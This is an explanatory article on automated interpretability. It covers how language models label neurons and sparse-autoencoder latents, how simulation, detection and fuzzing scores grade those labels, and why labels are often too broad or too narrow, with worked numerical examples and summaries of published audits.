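# How Automatically Generated Labels for Neurons and Features Mislead

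## How features get labels and what a label claims

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in plain words, what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. Each description is a short phrase, such as "common idioms" or "days of the week", for a single unit inside the network. Researchers use these descriptions to search a model for a concept, to choose units to amplify or suppress, and to compare methods of breaking a network into parts. Nobody can check them all by hand, because even GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is very small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons.

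A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every neuron produces a number, its activation, which is high in some contexts and low or zero in most others. Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input rather than to just one, such as the names of months. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. On this account, each concept corresponds to a direction (a particular combination of many neurons), and the directions overlap, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

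A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this overlap. Its encoder turns the vector of activations at one token, *x*, into a much longer list of numbers, *z*, almost all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

z = σ(Ax + b)  and  x̂ = Dz + c

Here σ is a function that leaves only a few entries above zero, and training adjusts *A*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make the rebuilt vector x̂ as close as possible to *x*. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and the matching column of *D* is the direction that the latent adds to the sum. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labelled SAEs with as many as 262,000 latents, of which fewer than 60 were active at any one token. Latents tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but they don't come with names either. Here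 "feature" means either a neuron or a latent, because the same procedure labels both.

### From activations to a label

The procedure comes from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied it to every neuron of GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 as the explainer, the model that writes the labels. Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to SAE latents and released the code as a software library called Delphi. *Automating interpretability with agents*, by Parkhamchuk and Payne, calls Delphi the current standard for the job.

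To label features, a researcher first runs a large body of text through the network and records how strongly each feature activates on each token. Bills and colleagues used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of mostly web text. Even with that much text, 15% of the latents in one SAE with 131,000 latents per layer never activated, so the run provided no examples from which to label them.

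The researcher picks a small set of snippets from this record on which the feature is active. Bills and colleagues took the five excerpts with the highest activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that the explainer had done better with strongly activating excerpts than with random ones. Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, drawn from across the feature's range of strengths, a choice that changes the resulting label considerably. Mixtures are also common. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top snippets with five from each quarter of the range.

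The prompt also has to show the explainer which tokens activate the feature. Bills and colleagues listed each token on its own line beside its activation, which makes the prompt long and the text very unnatural. Lee and colleagues kept the text whole and put brackets around the strongly activating words, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 886. This format improved the labels when GPT-3.5 was the explainer but made no significant difference with GPT-4. Delphi also marks tokens within the text. A worked example in its prompt reads "and he was <<over the moon>> to find", followed by the activation of each marked token.

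Finally, researchers prompt the explainer to describe what the snippets have in common. Paulo and colleagues instruct it to be concise, to ignore uninformative examples, and not to list several possible interpretations. For one latent, the snippets included "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer produced a phrase about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return. Such instructions make labels readable, but they leave little room to report that a feature responds to two unrelated things or that some snippets did not fit.

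### Grading the label

A second model, the scorer, then tests the label on fresh snippets. Three kinds of score are in wide use:

- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token from the label alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.
- **Detection:** the scorer reads whole snippets without marks and decides for each one whether the feature activates anywhere in it.
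- **Fuzzing:** the scorer reads snippets in which some tokens carry marks and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes.

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation. According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied their paper, more than 1,000 neurons got a label scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Paulo and colleagues added detection and fuzzing, largely because they estimated that simulation costs at least five times as much.

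Fuzzing, simulation and detection measure slightly different things. One latent in their study had the label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", which scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing this label requires telling a marked link from marked ordinary text, which is easy, whereas simulation requires working out which part of the link activates the latent. People's ratings of how well labels described snippets correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

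Recent work gives reasons not to treat a high score as proof of a good label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features and their labels. In these runs, the non-activating snippets carried 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the non-activating snippets, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (the average of its accuracy on activating and on non-activating snippets), compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen did not find that such shortcuts change which features score higher, so the problem affects the level of the scores more than comparisons between them.

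Comparing features by their label scores can also be unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it. When they only reworded the labels, this share stayed above 0.8 for simulation and detection scores but fell to about 0.25 for fuzzing scores. When they kept the corpus but drew a new random set of activating snippets, the share for simulation scores fell to roughly zero.

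### A label as a claim

What would it take for a label to be *true*? Scores do not settle this, since they depend on the scorer and on the test snippets. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, propose a strict reading. A label picks out a set of inputs, and it is correct if the feature activates on an input if and only if the input belongs to that set. "Years between 2000 and 2003" is then a claim that the neuron activates on "2001" and a claim that it stays silent on "pizza". (Whether 2000 and 2003 themselves count is something the English phrase leaves open. Huang and colleagues decided that they do.)

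For any input there are four possible outcomes:

| | Feature activates | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Input fits the label** | Hit | False alarm: the label is too broad here |
| **Input does not fit the label** | Miss: the label is too narrow here | Correct silence |

The counts in the table give a label's precision and recall. Precision is how often the feature activates on inputs that fit the label, or hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, or hits ÷ (hits + misses). Huang and colleagues used both to audit 300 of the highest-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL and found frequent false alarms and misses.

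In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gave an example that illustrates both errors: a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a corpus contains "stop" 100 times, 20 of them after "don't" and 10 after "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers all 30 activations, so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.3. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Both labels sound reasonable, and someone shown only a few snippets of "don't stop" couldn't choose between them.

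Precision is the harder of the two to test by far. Random text rarely contains the word "stop", so a scorer using the over-broad label will correctly reject nearly every random non-activating snippet. EleutherAI therefore looked for counterexamples among snippets that activate similar latents, meaning latents whose decoder directions are nearly the same. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes harder negatives of this sort alongside random ones.

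A label's precision also depends on the mix of inputs used to test it, so a precision figure means little unless that mix is known. Suppose a feature activates on one snippet in 10,000, which is if anything a high rate for an SAE latent, and that its label fits every activating snippet and 1% of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets, the label's precision is 99%. On ordinary text it is about 1%, because false alarms outnumber hits by a hundred to one.

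The terminology varies across the original papers. Paulo and colleagues write of "sensitivity" and "specificity". In standard usage, sensitivity means recall, but specificity is the share of *non-activating* inputs that the label correctly excludes. In the example above, specificity is 99% however poor the precision is. Parkhamchuk and Payne group labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow under "sensitivity". Van der Ben and colleagues use a purity score that reverses the comparison by measuring whether strong activations occur only on the labelled concept, and its "precision" is closer to what recall means here.

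The if-and-only-if reading simplifies activation by treating it as all or nothing. Paulo and colleagues defend this for SAE latents because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so knowing *whether* it is active already accounts for most of the variation in its activations. However, a barely active token then counts as much as the most active one in the corpus.

### Where a wrong label comes from

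When a label fails the if-and-only-if test, the cause may be the snippets shown to the explainer. If none of them contains "won't", the label "'stop' after 'don't'" summarizes them well but is still wrong for the feature, and a more capable explainer would write the same label.

The explainer can also misread sufficient evidence. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a latent in Gemma 2, a language model from Google, that activates on tokens ending in the letter "u". Delphi labeled it as a detector of short substrings. The marked tokens shared the "u" ending, but the explainer is itself a language model, and language models process text as whole tokens and often have trouble with spelling.

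Or the feature may have no short description. OpenAI raised the possibility at the outset that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept for which people have no word. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that lacking a short description is different from lacking a pattern. Acting as their own test subjects, they looked at sets of five snippets, four of which activated a latent, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right 64% of the time without any label, against 20% for guessing, so people can often recognise what a latent responds to without putting it into a sentence.

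A low score does not show which of these cases applies. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results on GPT-2 XL partly to neurons with no simple function and partly to the method's failure to detect functions that do exist, and Paulo and Belrose object to label-based scores for much the same reason. Changing one component at a time gives some indication of the cause. If new snippets fix the label, the old ones were probably at fault. If a better explainer fixes it using the same snippets, the problem was probably the first explainer. If neither helps, the feature itself may be at fault, although both replacements could also have been inadequate.

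Neuronpedia lists two labels for one GPT-2 neuron. GPT-4 Turbo's is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's describes mentions of a specific NBA player together with sequences of repeated numerals. If a label claims that the neuron activates if and only if the text matches the description, the two can't both be right. One of the explainers may have misread its snippets, but the labels could also differ without any misreading if the neuron is polysemantic and each label describes a different part of what it does. The labels alone are not much use for telling which happened.

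### What activates a feature and what the feature does

The discussion so far covers which inputs activate a feature. How the feature affects the network's output is a separate question, and answering one may not answer the other. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The label "full stops" would be correct whether the neuron signals to later layers that the next word should start with a capital letter or keeps count of sentences.

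The reverse also happens. Researchers at EleutherAI identified a latent that activated on a mix of function words and punctuation, and the explainer found no interesting pattern in them. The researchers then multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the matrix the network uses to turn its internal state into scores for the next token. The tokens that the latent promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself". When given that list, the explainer revised its label to mention female pronouns.

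Testing a claim about a feature's effects requires changing the feature and observing the output. Huang and colleagues give the network a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replace one neuron's activation with the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the network should answer 2001. A neuron can activate on years with perfect precision and recall and still fail this test, because the network may not use it for the task.

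Paulo and colleagues measured how well labels for SAE latents predicted activations and how well labels could describe the effects of intervening on the latents, and found a slight negative correlation between the two. One of their latents makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its ordinary label, written from the text that activates it, scored 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5.

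## Labels broader or narrower than the feature

A label can name the right kind of thing but cover too much or too little of it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, think most real failures are of this kind. Their examples are a neuron that activates only on dogs but is labelled "animals", which is too broad, and one that activates on all cats but is labelled "black cat", which is too narrow.

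A label is too broad if it fits every input that activates the feature and also fits some that don't. Its recall is then 1 and its precision is less than 1. A label is too narrow if every input it fits activates the feature, but it misses other inputs that also activate it. Its precision is then 1 and its recall is less than 1. Some labels have both problems. For example, "brown animals" is a poor label for the dog neuron because it includes brown cows, which don't activate the neuron, and misses white dogs, which do.

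Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron in the example activates on pets (the dogs and the cat).

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap here is the number of pictures in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from the broader label "animal", and precision alone can't distinguish it from narrower labels like "dog" or "cat".

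Many other failures fit this scheme. "Birds" is too broad for a neuron that activates only on birds in flight, because the label omits a condition. A label that names only one of the several things a polysemantic neuron responds to is too narrow. A label that names the right category is also too broad, at least in the set sense, if the neuron doesn't activate on some arbitrary members of that category. The scheme doesn't work for labels so vague that nobody can say which inputs fit them.

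Whether a label that is too broad does more harm than one that is too narrow depends on the use. Suppose a developer builds a monitor for insults from a latent labeled "insults". If the latent activates only on insults about someone's intelligence, the label is too broad and the monitor will miss most insults. If the latent activates on all hostile language, the label is too narrow and the monitor will also flag hostile language that contains no insult. The developer can tell from these false alarms that something is wrong, but gets no such sign when the monitor misses an insult.

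### Why over-broad labels pass

OpenAI noticed overly broad labels while it was still developing its labelling method. Its 2023 paper credits Leo Gao with first noticing the problem and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. The neuron activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" received a high score.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose that one snippet in 5,000 contains "don't stop" or "can't stop", and that one in 500 contains some other use of "stop". Other uses then outnumber the activating ones by ten to one, and the label "the word 'stop'" has a precision of about 9%. Now grade it on five activating snippets and five random ones. All five activating snippets contain "stop", so the scorer gets them right. The label fails only if another use of "stop" appears among the five random snippets, and the chance of that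 is

1 − (499/500)⁵ ≈ 0.01

A label that is wrong for ten of every eleven uses of "stop" goes undetected 99% of the time. Raising the number of random snippets to 50 would expose the error only about 10% of the time, and a 50% chance of exposing it would take nearly 350.

Labels that are too narrow are easier to detect than labels that are too broad. Suppose 40% of the feature's activations follow "can't" and the label mentions only "don't". Five random activating snippets will include at least one "can't" 92% of the time. Sampling the feature's activations will therefore usually turn up a counterexample to a narrow label, whereas the counterexamples to a broad label are scattered through the text that doesn't activate the feature, which is nearly all text.

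Huang and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI calculated each simulation score from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. If a fraction *p* of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5*p* when *p* is small. Any particular year is rare in a large corpus, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. But on a test set of strings that fit the label, half of them "2000" and half "2001", its precision is 0.50.

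The same gap in the evidence affects how the label is written, before any grading. An explainer given only activating snippets has no evidence against the broader label, and "stop" is shorter than "stop at the end of a negated imperative or a statement of inability". Larger SAEs probably make this worse, because their latents are more specific and activate on fewer inputs, so an ordinary English noun phrase is more likely to be too broad.

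### Which scores register which error

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a test of the scores themselves. They began with a correct label, written as a list of ones and zeros marking which inputs fit it, and damaged it in two ways:

- **Missing Labels Test:** delete about half the ones at random, which makes the label too narrow.
- **Extra Labels Test:** add ones at random until there are about twice as many, which makes the label too broad.

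A usable score ought to fall in both cases. They asked for very little, a drop of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a score if it fell for more than 90% of neurons. They ran 18 different scores through both tests in eight settings, covering image models and language models, and also on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. For real neurons, the share on which the score fell was as follows for some of the common choices:

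| Score | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, unselected inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

(AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen activating input gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen silent one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.)

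The two correlation rows use the same formula, but in the first, half the inputs come from the very top of the neuron's activation range, as in OpenAI's simulation scoring. This sampling alone makes the score unreliable for over-broad labels, because it makes correlation behave more like recall, which is calculated only from strong activations.

The failing scores miss overly broad labels mainly when neurons rarely activate. For simulated neurons that activated on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall fell when the extra labels were added. As the neurons became rarer, the drop in the failing scores shrank towards zero. This is a problem for SAE latents, since training pushes them to activate rarely. It also matters for current practice, because *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports how well its labels predict activation as an AUC. With random inactive snippets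 as the only negatives, the AUC could hide a good deal of over-breadth.

The Extra Labels Test broadens a correct label by adding random inputs to it, which may not resemble how real labels become too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories instead and got essentially identical results. They also checked how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation averaged 0.88 on unselected inputs and 0.66 on the top-and-random mixture.

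Even with F1 or correlation, an over-broad label lowers the score only if the sample contains inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature. With the invented frequencies above, an unselected sample would need thousands of snippets to include more than a handful of stray uses of "stop", and even fewer of the snippets would activate the feature. Small mixed samples avoid the expense of having a language model judge thousands of snippets for every feature.

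### An audit of the best GPT-2 XL labels

The clearest measurement of both errors is from 2023. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels, written by GPT-4, scored at least 0.8 in simulation.

To find false alarms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and place each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated there. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron activated and asked GPT-3.5 whether each sequence fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and excluded the wrong and ambiguous ones. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, for which they used a pattern-matching program instead.

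The labels tested were the top 0.6% of the collection by score. Their average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons did not activate on more than a third of the phrases the labels described. Their average recall was 0.50, meaning that about half of what activated the neurons fell outside the labels. The resulting F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so the labels did carry information.

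Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were not better. The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so a researcher can't use simulation scores to pick the most accurate labels from the top of the list. The scores may still separate good labels from terrible ones, since all 300 lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

The individual cases suggest that broad and narrow errors often occur together. One neuron, labeled "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", activated on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist in the group", which is clearly a comparison. It also activated in a sentence about hostility being palpable. Another neuron, labeled "color-related words", activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". It also activated in a sentence about someone opening a bakery.

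The audit measured recall strictly, counting a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. GPT-4 had written the labels from each neuron's five strongest excerpts, so some of the misses must be weak activations that the labels were not written to cover. The precision figure depends on which phrases GPT-3.5 chose, and it gives each phrase equal weight, however rare the phrase is in real text.

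Huang and colleagues tested whether groups of neurons with similar labels would fit a label better than single neurons do. They fitted a weighted sum of several neurons' activations to each label. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons chosen for their similar labels, and to 0.69 with 16 chosen at random. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more neurons to fit, and very little from choosing them by their labels.

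### What happened when the researchers intervened

Someone who wants to change how a model handles numbers might start by looking up the neurons whose labels mention numbers. Huang and colleagues tested this approach with the swap described earlier, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different prompt.

They picked out labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which covered some 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the labels. They then built tasks that depend on those concepts and that GPT-2 XL solves perfectly, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task they swapped larger and larger groups of neurons. They chose either the neurons with the best-scoring labels for the concept, random neurons, or the neurons whose activations had tracked the relevant tokens most closely.

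On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by number labels did better than random ones, but still far worse than neurons chosen for tracking the tokens. An editor who used the labels to decide which weights to change would mostly do no better than choosing neurons at random.

The labels don't fully explain this. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Even in the first layer, where the effects were most concentrated, it took the best 20% of neurons, which is hundreds of neurons, to account for 80% of the effect. The token-tracking method also had an advantage because it used activations on the test inputs. Still, the method's results show that a simple look at the activations could find better neurons, and that much of the information needed to find them was missing from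 the labels.

Broad labels may be part of the reason. The label "numerical values" could describe both a neuron in the first layer that detects a number and one in a middle layer that helps compare two numbers. Both would be candidates for changing in any task about numbers, but at most one would be the right choice.

### Looking for near misses

The obvious way to fix overly broad labels is to stop relying on random text for counterexamples. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, a good example of such a sentence would be "we had to stop for petrol".

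Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one near miss in five contains another use of "stop". Five near misses would then expose the over-broad label 67% of the time, compared with 1% for five random snippets, and twenty would expose it 99% of the time. Replacing random snippets with near misses adds almost no grading work, because the scorer reads the same number of snippets.

Ma and colleagues also have the explainer write each label as separate components instead of one free phrase. The explainer builds and revises the label step by step, following a tree of alternatives. This format addresses their two complaints about existing labels, that they are too broad and that they neglect polysemanticity. They report that the structured format and the tree-based explainer both improved the labels, and that the near-miss sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

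One source of near misses is snippets that activate a similar latent. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests labels on up to 50 such snippets that don't activate the feature, along with up to 50 activating snippets and 50 random inactive ones. The method depends on the SAE having a suitable similar latent. If no similar latent activates on ordinary uses of "stop", the near misses won't include those uses, and the over-broad label will pass again. Mistakes on near misses can show that a label is too broad, but not how often it would mislead someone in practice, because precision depends on the mix of inputs.

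A language model can also write the counterexamples. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* to test features that supposedly detect reasoning. They also insert tokens into text to see whether those tokens alone activate the feature. Model-written counterexamples suit labels for abstract concepts, where a corpus search for near misses may have little to guide it.

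Tests that use model-written examples can miss labels that are too narrow. Many tests have a model write text that fits the label, then treat the rest of a dataset as text that doesn't fit. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of the rest will fit anyway. If the label is "cats", for example, the dataset will already contain text about cats. Most of these tests therefore use scores that leave out such unmarked cases. Those scores fail the Missing Labels Test, which means they may not drop when a label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining precision on generated text with recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did.

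### Training the explainer on activations

Another approach gives the explainer feedback from the feature. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent writes several candidate labels for a latent, designs experiments to test them, observes the activations and revises the labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the feedback to train the explainer, so that it writes a better label the first time.

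Their explainer doesn't read snippets at all. It receives the latent's decoder direction, which the researchers add to its internal state at a placeholder token in the prompt, and it learns to put that direction into words. Training starts with ordinary imitation of existing labels from Neuronpedia. After that, for each new latent, the explainer writes several candidate labels and a separate model writes a few texts to fit each candidate. The researchers run the texts through the network and give each candidate the score

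s(e) = max a(t), over the texts *t* written from label *e*

where *a(t)* is the latent's activation on the text. They pair the best candidate with one that scored clearly lower but, where possible, not hopelessly so. A standard technique called direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the explainer to make the better label of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. They repeat the whole cycle once, with fresh candidates from the improved explainer.

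Neuronpedia's label for one latent in Gemma 2 9B, for example, was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to fit this label, about wrapping a button in an HTML template, produced an activation of zero. The trained explainer's label refers to the programming language Dart, its core library and a particular file from Flutter, a toolkit for building apps in Dart. A text written to fit that label produced an activation of 135.5, well above Neuronpedia's highest stored value of 80.6. Neuronpedia's label had the right general subject, but it covered all of web development, while the latent responds to something much closer to one language.

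He and colleagues measured this more generally with generative accuracy, which tests whether texts written from a label activate the latent. This is roughly similar to precision. In the earlier of the two layers they studied in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored 21%. Labels by GPT-5 scored 39%, those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%, and those by the trained explainer scored 46%. The trained explainer scored highest in all six layers tested across three models, beating the next best method by 3 to 9 percentage points.

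The training may correct labels that are too broad, or it may make them too narrow. In an example from He and colleagues, one latent's label after imitation was "references to naval ships and their specifications", with a generative accuracy of zero. The first round of feedback added shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and accuracy rose to 0.8. The second added the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and accuracy reached 1. The latent may activate more strongly on the Royal Navy than on other navies. But if it also activates on French and American shipbuilding, the final label is too narrow, and generative accuracy would still be 1.

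The training score also doesn't reward a label for covering more of what activates the latent, and a detailed list of triggers gives the writing model more of them to include. The Dart text, for instance, packs the file name, the core library, the Zone class and an asynchronous operation into a single sentence. Its very high activation is good evidence that the label contains real triggers, but much weaker evidence that the label marks the latent's limits. Because the score takes the maximum, a broad label can also score well from one lucky text. He and colleagues report a separate input score, meant to measure how accurately a label describes activating inputs. The trained explainer led on that score in five of the six layers, though by less than half a point in two of them. A check of recall on ordinary text, like the one in the 2023 audit, would test for narrowness more directly.

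### Labels written by newer models

Better explainers have reduced breadth errors but not eliminated them. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 nearly doubled generative accuracy in that layer of Gemma 2 9B, yet most of the texts written from GPT-5's labels still failed to activate the latent. Some of these failures clearly come from over-broad labels, but not all, since a label can also describe the wrong thing altogether. GPT-5 labelled one latent in Llama 3.1 8B as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". According to the trained explainer, the latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. A text full of such titles activated it strongly, while a text with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. He and colleagues class GPT-5's label as a hallucination, but it is also too broad, as in the "stop" example, because "hates" is only one of thousands of third-person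 singular verbs ending in "-s".

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They built a detector of AI-written text from SAE latents so that people could inspect its decisions, and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label each latent in at most 20 words. In an informal check, they compared some of the labels with regular expressions, which are exact patterns for matching text. About half of these labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the other half were too broad, to varying degrees. They give the example of a feature for "Tom" after "Hello", which has the same form as "stop" after "don't".

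Rank correlation failed both of the tests that Oikarinen and colleagues ran, although they sampled inputs slightly differently. The inactive documents were also an ordinary sample, not near misses. If a latent followed the "stop" pattern, those documents might well contain no other use of the word. The explainer would then have no evidence that the label should mention "don't", and the scorer could not detect the omission, so a label that was too broad could still clear the threshold.

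## Labels that fit only the strongest activations

An explainer that is given only the text that activates a feature most strongly tends to write labels that are too narrow, because they leave out the weaker activations, which usually far outnumber the strong ones. Labels tend to be too broad when the explainer is given no examples of text that doesn't activate the feature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent activates on 100,000 tokens of a corpus:

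| Text | Tokens | Average activation | Summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, strong | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 |
| Wine, weak | 35,000 | 1 | 35,000 |
| Legal contracts, weak | 60,000 | 0.5 | 30,000 |

The twenty strongest activations are 0.02% of the total, and all of them are about wine. An explainer that reads those twenty will write "wine", a label with a recall of 40%. Doubling the sample to forty changes nothing, since the first contract comes somewhere after the 5,000th strongest activation. Twenty activations chosen at random, on the other hand, would miss the contracts about once in 90 million tries. (If the latent responded to wine and contracts equally strongly, the top twenty would probably include both, and the difficulty would be how to label a mixture.)

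More text makes the problem worse, because the top twenty activations become a smaller share of the total. In a corpus ten times as large, they would be 0.002% of the activations. In a very small corpus, the problem can disappear. Van der Ben and colleagues searched 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens and found 258 latents in Pythia-160M, a small language model, that activated on at least one sequence. Only 143 of them activated on ten or more. The other 115 activated on fewer than ten, so their "top ten" included every sequence that activated them.

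Many pipelines now add some weaker snippets. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) follows the defaults of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The explainer reads the 10 strongest snippets and 5 more chosen by importance sampling, which favours strong activations without taking only the strongest. In the wine example, if the chance of picking a snippet is proportional to its activation, those five would include at least one contract 81% of the time. But one contract among fourteen snippets about wine is easy to dismiss as noise. SAEBench then grades the label on 2 more top snippets, 10 importance-sampled ones and 2 random ones. About three of the twelve activating snippets would be contracts, so the label "wine" would lose some marks but could still get a decent score.

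### How the text changes with strength

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early Anthropic study of SAEs, examined the whole range of each feature's activations. In earlier work, researchers had read only the top examples, which made polysemantic neurons look as if they had a single meaning. To avoid this, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues divided each feature's range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 intervals of equal width. One of them, who did not know which features were neurons and which were latents, then scored 412 intervals from 162 features for how well the text fitted an overall interpretation. The text from stronger intervals fitted better.

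A label's fit at different activation strengths is easier to measure exactly for a latent that responds to Arabic script, because a program can recognise the script from its character codes. Arabic made up 81% of all the tokens on which the latent was active, 98% of those with activations above 5, and only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Even 25% is nearly 200 times Arabic's 0.13% share of the training text, so the weak activations were far from random.

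A label can appear not to fit because the test used to check it is faulty. Bricken and colleagues also studied a latent for DNA sequences, using a program that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The program and the latent often disagreed at weak activations. The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and found that the latent had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. The program had missed sequences with spaces in them, such as "TGG AGT", and the "5'-" that scientists write at the start of a sequence.

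In 2024 Anthropic extended this work to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. For each of several latents, Claude 3 Opus graded roughly 1,000 activating snippets on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label fits cleanly). For a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while some of the weaker ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks. A latent for transit infrastructure activated weakly on instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts.

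A forum post from the same year, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge". In Anthropic's own grading, text at the latent's median activation is rated irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates, by eye from a graph, that under 10% of activations fit the name. It also criticises intervals of equal width, which give the top of the range as much space as the bottom even if the bottom contains nearly all the activations. Deciles, which each contain a tenth of the activations, would show how uncommon the strong ones are.

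Later measurements on other models show the same decline. In EleutherAI's tests on GPT-2, weak activations were harder to predict from the labels, especially in SAEs with fewer latents. Paulo and colleagues found lower accuracy on weak activations even when the labels were written from snippets covering the whole range of activation strengths. In an audit of 50 features, Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that weak activations were noisier.

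### Sampling across the range

Does it help to show the explainer weaker snippets? Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them, using more than 500 latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They tested every label on 100 non-activating snippets and 100 activating ones, ten from each decile of the latent's range. The median scores were:

| Snippets shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
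|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating snippets | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The embedding score uses a small model to turn the label and the snippets into vectors. It measures how reliably the activating snippets are closer to the label than the other snippets are.

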